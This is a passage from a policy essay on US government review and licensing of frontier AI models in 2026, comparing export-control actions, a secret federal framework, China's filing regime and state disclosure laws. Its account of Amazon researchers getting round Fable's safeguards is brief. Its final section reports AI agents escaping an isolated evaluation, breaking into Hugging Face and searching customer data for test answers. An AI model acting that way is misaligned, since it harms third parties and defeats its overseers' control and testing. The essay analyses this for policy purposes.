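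The order's 30 days run up to the day the developer plans to give the model to the other trusted partners, although S&P Global and others have described them as running up to public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before everyone else does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That statement applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

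### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations that were using it to defend their systems.

On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export license before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check every user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

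Officials gave several reasons. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, according to an official, the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps in a few weeks.

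The immediate cause seems to have been a report from Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't have to.

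Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier releases. The company still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in a statute.

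On June 26 Lutnick allowed government-approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable was back the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter against the technique in Amazon's report and had promised the government earlier access to future models, as well as staff and computing power for testing them.

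### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. About 20 partners got access at first, and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

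OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 26, 2026) that it had agreed to begin with a preview because this looked like the surest route to a general release within weeks. It did not want such a process to become the long-term default because, it said, the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and foreign partners. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, 12 days after the preview began.

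### A seven-page framework that nobody can read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House said they had met the deadline. On August 4 they described it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and said they would not publish it.

According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

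The restriction on employees covers theft and internal use, which a review of releases alone would miss. But if companies submit only nearly finished models, much of the internal use will have happened before the restriction begins.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government's index lists a seven-page framework dated July 31 and 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, identifying partners cleared for early access to a model. The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were still approving partners two months after GPT-5.6's general release. In early November the framework was still secret,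 and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government could withhold it.

### Is this licensing?

People with very different politics call this de facto licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, complained to Semafor of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps created a license only in combination, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

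The June 12 letter made it illegal for Anthropic to serve foreign users without a license, so the licensing requirement was formal rather than de facto. However, according to a Harvard Law Review essay, it is unsettled whether a model's reply to a foreign user counts as an export.

OpenAI had received only a request and could legally have launched GPT-5.6 anyway. But Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path. A developer who hears that will probably wait for an answer before launching. The critics' label is therefore fair for the leading developers of closed models, but not for companies with less advanced or open-weight models, which can still publish without asking anyone.

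### Did the withdrawal make anyone safer?

For 18 days, switching off Fable kept foreign intelligence services, and everyone else, from misusing it. How much this helped depends on what they could have used instead. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and many weaker ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If Anthropic's results are right, a Chinese intelligence officer did not need Fable for this kind of work.

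Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and it tested only what Amazon had reported. An attacker might have got much further by combining Amazon's technique with others. The government may have had evidence of this, but it has not made any public. Strengthening the government's defenses is equally hard to assess as a reason. Eighteen days might have been enough to fix some important systems, but officials have not said what they fixed.

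The clearest improvement is the new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Companies routinely fix such weaknesses, so Anthropic might have built it without the order, though probably with less urgency. If the technique exposed only abilities that other models already offered, blocking it did little to reduce the risk of a serious attack.

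The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 was weaker. Anthropic had given it only to selected organizations that were looking for flaws to fix. Withdrawing it deprived these defenders of their best tool for at least two weeks and took nothing from attackers who had no access. It could have reduced the risk only if the model might otherwise have leaked through one of the organizations or its foreign staff. Lutnick wrote on June 26 that the department had looked at the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate, a review it could have done before cutting off the defenders.

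A defender of the order could argue, with some merit, that officials had to act on incomplete evidence, and that mistakenly withdrawing a closed model does little harm because the developer can switch it back on. But the withdrawal's only benefit is preventing harm, and it prevents little if attackers have good substitutes.

A larger gap in the framework is that it covers only closed models. Open models need a review before release even more than closed ones do, because nobody can recall published weights. The exemption may do little harm while open models lag well behind, but it becomes a serious case of vertical misalignment once they catch up. Officials told companies in August that they were considering including open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

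### What did it cost?

The delays were short compared with almost any other kind of licensing. GPT-5.6 reached the general public in about two weeks, while a typical drug review takes most of a year. A statutory review lasting the full 30 days would have delayed it longer. Most GPT-5.6 customers lost only the improvement over OpenAI's previous model, but Fable's customers lost a product they had already begun to build into their work.

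Foreign users fared worse. The June 12 order singled them out, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. A German hospital using the model to look for flaws in its network would have been a defender too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. Allies therefore have a reason to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, including Chinese models, which Washington can't switch off. If many of them do, the US government will have less influence over the models they use.

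The export controls also made it harder for companies to plan. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says they created uncertainty for cloud-computing firms as well as AI developers. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government before the launch, but this did not protect it from the controls three days after the launch. A developer might conclude that cooperating brings little benefit, although one that refuses to cooperate may fare worse.

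Some of these problems would occur under any system that makes developers wait. Others came from using export law in an emergency or from the lack of public rules, so licensing is not to blame for all of them.

| Cost | Would a published licensing law have the same cost? | What could reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers wait for a better model | Yes, during every review | A short deadline |
| Defenders wait too | Yes, unless the law treats them differently | Early access for defenders |
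| A popular model vanishes overnight | Only in emergencies | Review before release, with notice before a withdrawal |
| Users lose access because of their nationality | No, this came from export law | Conditions based on how people use the model |
| Developers don't know which models are covered | Much less often | Published definitions and a way to get a ruling |
| Nobody can check for favoritism | No, if the agency has to explain its decisions | Published reasons and review by a court |

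Only the first two rows are evidence against licensing itself. The episode is also a poor test of licensing's main advantage, which is that the decision is supposed to come before anyone depends on the model. The GPT-5.6 preview was closer to a real license and caused much less disruption. But the public doesn't know what officials learned from it or what would have made them say no, so we can't tell whether the review caught anything.

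### Secrecy and accountability

The government has some good reasons for secrecy. If it published the cyber benchmark, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers could learn which weaknesses officials worry about. In its reply to Protect Democracy, the government also said the names of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. Those names could help a hacker find organizations with early access to a powerful model.

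These reasons don't justify hiding everything. An agency can keep its test questions private and still publish which dangers it tests for, the deadline for a decision and the grounds for refusal. Even a few pages of public rules would help developers who weren't at the August meeting. Semafor reports that some in the industry worry these developers may stay out of the voluntary review because they know too little about it. If they did, the government would have less information about new models.

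Secrecy makes abuse easier as well. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, the public might never find out. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) similarly objects that unpublished rules conflict with the rule of law.

The June order has already raised this kind of suspicion. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models, and Transformer says it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The later limits on OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the government, and the fairly quick end to the controls make pure retaliation less likely. But nobody can settle the question without seeing the government's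 evaluation, and if the administration did act in good faith, it can't prove that while the evaluation stays secret.

Outsiders have also lost a source of information. Officials told the Commerce Department's testing center to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the June order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

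### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which are public and have been in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering some services to the public in mainland China. The requirement covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. It doesn't apply to training a model, using it inside a company or offering it only abroad.

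The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also directs online censorship, runs the process. A company gives the administration's provincial office an application form, its own assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labeling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office checks the file and sends it to the national office for a decision. The process works as a license to release, though officials call it a filing, because a company can't launch its service until it passes. Products built on a model that has already passed usually need only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

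TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out what companies should test, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document requires a company to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The company must check the answers to at least 1,000 of them by hand, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. American regulators could sensibly copy the last requirement, because it penalizes a company for blocking harmless requests, as Anthropic's new filter sometimes does.

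By the end of 2024, 302 services had passed, 238 of them that year, and the total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. This shows that a government can process many AI products if the tests are standardized and the companies do most of the work. The totals don't include services that failed, so they can't show how strict the reviewers are. Companies still face some uncertainty despite the published criteria. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first review without a clear explanation and that the process took months.

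The system's tests closely match the goal of controlling what chatbots say in public. The first group of risks in the 2024 document is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The other groups include discrimination, violations of privacy and inaccurate answers. The document also tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these risks. A model could therefore meet every numerical requirement and still be dangerous in the ways that worry supporters of frontier licensing.

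The geographic limit also matters because a Chinese developer can publish a model's weights for people abroad to download, and assessing its chatbot in China does not stop a foreign attacker from using them. The 346 approvals are therefore evidence that a government can run a large review, but they provide hardly any evidence that the review makes people safer from catastrophic risks.

China's system also uses the same paperwork for safety and political control. A test of whether a chatbot will explain how to make explosives looks much like a test of whether it will discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and the same officials can require both. China's example shows how little a government would have to change to use a safety review for censorship, though it doesn't prove that licensing leads to censorship elsewhere, because China censored the internet long before it had chatbots. Anyone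 can read the political tests in the Chinese document, but outsiders can't confirm that the American framework contains none, because it is secret.

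## Would licensing entrench the largest companies?

Licensing could benefit the largest AI developers even if officials never abused their power to approve models. If only a few companies can afford a license, the public may get safer models but less competition. Guha and colleagues count this among the main "horizontal misalignments" of licensing, meaning conflicts between one regulatory goal and another.

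In 2026 the issue became a public quarrel between Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar until March and still advises him on technology. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Sacks thinks the rules Amodei favors would protect Anthropic from its competitors.

### How a license keeps competitors out

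Part of the cost of a license is the same for small and large applicants. A laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices make a virus needs as many participants for a start-up's model as for Northfield's. In the earlier example, a thorough test of Heron cost $50 million, or 2.5% of the $2 billion that releasing Heron was worth to Northfield. For a start-up whose model was worth $100 million, the same test would cost half the model's value.

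Waiting also hurts small companies more. Northfield can keep selling its older models during a review, while a start-up with one product has to pay its staff without income, and a refusal could bankrupt it. Investors know this before they put in money, so many of the competitors that licensing kept out would never apply, and nobody could count them.

Large companies can also influence what the license requires. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may cost each customer only a few dollars, so hardly any customers fight it, while each protected company gains enough to have good reason to lobby. Stigler expected industries to ask for control over who enters the market and for limits on substitutes, as butter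 producers did with margarine. His theory fits taxi permits better than pollution limits, which factories have usually opposed.

Licensing could entrench the largest companies even without corruption. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that regulators in technical fields know less than the companies do and find it hard not to defer to them. Frontier developers designed many of the existing safety tests, so an agency in a hurry would probably start with those. A smaller company might then have to copy Anthropic's or OpenAI's procedures even if it had a cheaper way to get the same protection.

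Ball says technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to competition. He worries more about other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A single powerful regulator would give them all one place to lobby, for example for a rule requiring a licensed professional to check an AI system's work. Such a rule would hurt large developers as well as small ones.

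### Evidence from other licensed fields

Most of the evidence comes from licenses for workers. The economists Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2019), whose work Guha and colleagues cite, studied occupations that some American states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing raised wages, reduced employment and cut the total value workers and consumers got from the occupation by an average of 12%. Workers bore most of the loss, largely because they had to spend time qualifying.

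That estimate comes from occupations that only some states license, so it leaves out surgeons, whom every state licenses. It also measures benefits by what customers will pay for a licensed worker, whereas most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would not be the developer's customers. The study is good evidence that licensing has an economic cost, but the 12% figure is little help in judging whether licensing frontier AI would be worth it.

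Midwife licensing is a more encouraging case. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2016) compared states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that requiring a license reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. Licensing can therefore save lives when the work is dangerous and customers can't easily judge who is competent. But doctors already knew that clean hands and instruments prevented many fatal infections, so officials had something useful to require. An AI agency would have much less settled knowledge on which to base its license conditions.

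Guha and colleagues also cite evidence from medical services and accounting that quality improves less and less as requirements get stricter. If AI is similar, a short list of important tests might provide most of the safety while harming competition much less.

Benjamin McMichael (2017) found that states were more likely to have health care licensing laws where physicians' groups spent more on politics. This doesn't prove that the money caused the laws, since doctors may spend more where a legislature is already considering such laws. A handful of AI developers could organize more easily than thousands of doctors, though until recently they wanted different things. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of each other on November 30, 2026. A follower of Stigler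 would find that suspicious, but the companies might also agree because the danger is real.

Drugs are the usual example of an expensive license. Olivier Wouters and colleagues (2020) estimated that the median cost of developing a new medicine was $1.141 billion, but they had usable data for only 63 of the 355 products that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. The figure is also higher than the cost of getting approval, because it includes the cost of discovering the drug and of developing others that failed. Companies would spend much of that money even without an FDA.

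AI developers would have less time than drug companies to recover their costs, because a patent can protect a new drug from copies for years, while a frontier model may be out of date in months. Even a license that cost a small fraction of $1.141 billion could therefore discourage an AI start-up. Medical devices give another reason for concern, since Guha and colleagues cite a study which found that novel high-risk devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies.

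Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. He accepts that big chains find the rules easier to follow. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is a poor guide to an industry with only five or six frontier developers, where customers might well notice if one gave up.

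### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

Sacks has made this charge since October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In August 2026 Sacks said a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue driver's licenses in the US, and predicted long lines for model approval.

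In September Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sacks replied that the leading companies were free to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks objected to their request for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". His worry is fair because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can raise prices whatever its purpose. A limit set by a public agency would carry less of that risk, provided the companies didn't write it.

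When Amodei published a more detailed plan on November 30, Sacks again called it regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote him saying the plan would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

Amodei had answered the general charge in August. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, such as rules requiring stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. He would also slow only the very best models, not developers who are catching up. He thinks that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because the best models need so much computing, and that fair institutions can restrain the companies that benefit.

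Both men have interests at stake, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and venture capitalists make money from start-ups. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to giving so much influence to the head of the company that is winning it. That objection would apply even if Amodei were completely sincere.

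Whether licensing would entrench the largest companies depends partly on which companies the rules would burden. A limit that binds Anthropic but not the companies trying to catch up with it would be unlikely to protect Anthropic. The charge of entrenchment is much stronger if the same limit later applies to those companies too, which depends on where lawmakers set the threshold.

### Would exemptions protect smaller companies?

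In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he later said leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times as many.

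The gap is smaller for the Claude models Kaplan described, which took less than ten times the proposed amount of compute. But Sacks is right about the direction of the trend. Ball also argued in 2025 that a threshold that covers only the frontier today will later cover small companies that may not be able to comply.

Lawmakers could add an exemption based on a company's size. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish a basic report and report serious incidents, so Amodei overstates the exemption slightly when he describes smaller companies as completely exempt.

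Exempting small companies preserves competition but gives up some safety. Like the Warren and Graham bill, the exemption could miss a dangerous model from a start-up, and Guha and colleagues note that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. The exemption also gives a company just under the size limit a reason to stop growing, or to sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department.

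Restricting the rules to the few largest developers has the same weakness. It works well if only their models are dangerous, but badly if a small developer can match last year's best models before anyone has prepared for the danger.

It would be better to spare small companies the cost of review than to exempt them from it. The FDA can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug. An AI agency could go further and pay for the tests. Testing five small applicants a year at $50 million each would cost $250 million, 25 times what the government's AI testing center received in fiscal 2026. But Kahn reports that Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year in August, so a levy of less than half a percent of those sales would raise enough. Congress would need to set the levy itself, or the agency might become reluctant to upset the companies that fund it.

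### Do training costs already keep most companies out?

Another reply is that a license hardly matters when training a frontier model costs so much. Whether that's true depends on the size of the training run. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, and a license requires $50 million of tests:

| Training run | Cost of renting the chips | How much the tests add |
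|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | $14 million | 360% |
| 10^26 operations | $139 million | 36% |
| 10^27 operations | $1.4 billion | 3.6% |

The tests are a minor expense for the largest run, but for the smallest they cost more than three times as much as the computing. The real percentages would be lower, because developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, but the difference between the rows would remain large.

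This reply also gets weaker over time. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^27 operations now would need about 2.8 × 10^25 in two years. The chips would then cost about $39 million, less than the tests. Licensing could become the biggest obstacle for a company trying to match the model later, even if it barely affected the first developer.

Recent events suggest companies can enter the market more cheaply. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The US government has accused some Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation. If low costs depend on copying, they help companies keep up with the leader more than overtake it. Followers still matter a lot to customers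 because they limit what the leader can charge.

High training costs are a good defense of licensing only for the most expensive models. They don't justify requiring a full set of tests at 10^25 operations, where the license itself could determine which companies can compete.

### What a license would do to open-weight models

Open-weight developers would have the most trouble with a license. A company that gives its model away may have little revenue to pay for tests. Ball's list of possible safeguards includes watching for illegal requests and making a model resist attempts to get around its restrictions. Even with more money, an open-weight developer often couldn't see how people use its model and couldn't stop them from removing its restrictions.

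A requirement that sounds neutral, such as "the developer must monitor misuse", could therefore ban publication of every model above the threshold. Companies that keep their models on their own servers would no longer face major competition from open models above that threshold, even if nobody had proposed a ban. Stigler made a similar point about substitutes, using the example of butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine.

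The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic copies. In the United States, a generic manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials if it shows that its product is equivalent to an approved drug. To reduce the problem in AI, an agency could likewise give a short review to an open-weight model that adds little to what people can already download. The agency would have to compare the model with other open models, because a closed model of equal ability still has safeguards and can be shut off. The baseline would also have to stay fixed, as with updates.

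Many smaller companies depend on open models. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks says the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor both built on Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. He was arguing against treating Chinese models as stolen property, but licensing could also make it harder for such companies to use open models if every modified version needed its own approval. If the agency had already assessed the original model without its safeguards, ordinary modifications would need no license, though a company that made the model much more capable would still need one.

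According to Axios, Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He doubts that open-weight models do much to spread power, because whoever owns the most chips can make the most use of the models. This is partly true, but open models also hold down prices. If ten companies rent out access to the same published model, none of them can charge much more than the others. If one company cuts off a customer's access, the customer can also move to another host or buy chips to run the model itself.

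A license might also fail to keep these models off the market. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) contrasts AI developers with banks, which accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model. If strict American rules only pushed open-weight development to other countries, American start-ups would lose domestic suppliers and attackers would still have the models.

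### What outsiders lose when they can't inspect a model

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal workings, remove its safeguards to see what it can do, and repeat another team's experiment on exactly the same model years later. If they can only use the model through a company's servers, they mostly see its answers, and the company can change the model halfway through a study or prohibit certain tests.

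Guha and colleagues warn that licensing could make it harder for users to expose harms. Openness can also support safety, since outside inspection is one of the ways people find out that a model is unsafe. An agency that restricted open models might later have less independent evidence for its decisions.

The agency could require developers to give qualified researchers access to closed models. This would preserve much of the benefit, but someone has to decide who is qualified, and a company may keep control over what the researchers publish. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, for example, but didn't.

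Another option is to delay publication of a model's weights instead of forbidding it. A developer might offer the model through its own servers for a year, then publish the weights if the danger turned out to be manageable. Researchers could meanwhile use older open models to study many questions, but not the abilities that appear only in the newest models, which are the ones a license is meant to control.

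In April 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but said this could change. He also treated whether the most capable models should be open as a separate question from whether open models are good in general. Amodei's position is compatible with the same distinction, so he and the defenders of open models disagree less about most existing models than about who should decide when a new one is too dangerous to publish.

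Nobody can recall published weights, so the agency has a strong reason to be cautious about a model that might help cause a catastrophe. But caution can do lasting damage to competition, because a developer that shuts down while waiting for a license won't reopen if the agency later grants one.

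## What can disclosure and registration do without a power to refuse?

California and New York have passed laws that make frontier developers publish safety documents and report certain incidents. Neither state makes developers wait for a license, so a slow agency can't drive a small company out of business by delaying one. Any protection from these laws depends on how people use the information.

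### How publicity is supposed to change conduct

If Northfield had to publish its safety tests for Heron, customers could choose a safer competitor and investors could ask for changes before putting in more money. Journalists could compare the document with what employees told them. A court could treat a false statement as deception, and legislators could find out which rules they needed. Northfield might improve Heron beforehand to avoid embarrassment.

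Customers are a weak source of pressure on developers. A hospital that uses Heron to schedule operations gets the same service whether or not Heron would help a novice make a virus, so most of the pressure has to come from people who don't use the product.

Publicity doesn't always work, even when the information is much easier to understand than a safety report on a frontier model. Los Angeles County began making restaurants post hygiene grades around 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) estimated that this cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Daniel Ho and two colleagues checked that result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before the grades appeared, and that other counties in the region showed the same improvement without changing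 their grading.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, protect unreleased models from theft and use outside assessors. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

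Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and they can cover a model months before the public hears of it.

The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

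The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This is close to Guha and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia. But a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that another chatbot gives it too, which closes the loophole of comparing each new model only with the last one.

SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But it protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of safety incidents. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who discovered a danger while cleaning Heron's training data might not be covered. California's general whistleblower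 law would still protect the engineer for reporting something illegal, but a company can do dangerous things without breaking any law.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. That is 0.05% of what releasing Heron was worth to Northfield, so the fine deters little unless there are many violations or the bad publicity costs far more.

### New York's RAISE Act

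New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is not yet in force. Davis Polk reports that legislators passed it in June 2025 and that Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that they amend it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Descriptions of the 2025 bill are a poor guide to New York's final RAISE Act. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.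 Legislators also changed the test for a "large" developer from compute to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the most duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above a revenue limit |
| Filing before work begins | None | A statement of who runs and owns the company |
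| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | For some employees | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law built on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports.

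### What registration adds

New York requires a form of registration. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement includes the company's identity, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. Large developers also share the cost of running the system, so the new office does not depend entirely on the state budget.

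In an emergency, officials would know whom to call. But the statement describes the company rather than its models, so New York wouldn't learn from it that Northfield was training Heron, how large the run was or when it would finish. A register of models and large training runs would be much more useful. Officials could use it to see which companies were approaching the frontier, and to plan tests or ask questions before a release.

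Guha and colleagues doubt that registration criteria would track risk, and they expect problems with evasion and the number of filings. Officials learn least about developers who don't register, and New York's revenue test leaves out obscure start-ups, whose models officials would most like to know about. Registration could also discourage independent testing. If operating an unregistered model were illegal, a student who modified an open-weight model to study it might have to register first. New York partly avoids this problem by exempting academic research.

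### The Hugging Face attack

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California later alleged in a complaint that the intrusion involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

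California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, as Pho reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| What a developer must report | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No |
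| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No, the known damage was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but there were no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

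The last row can be argued either way. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, and the evaluation was testing their hacking, not their willingness to deceive the company. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. The office of State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

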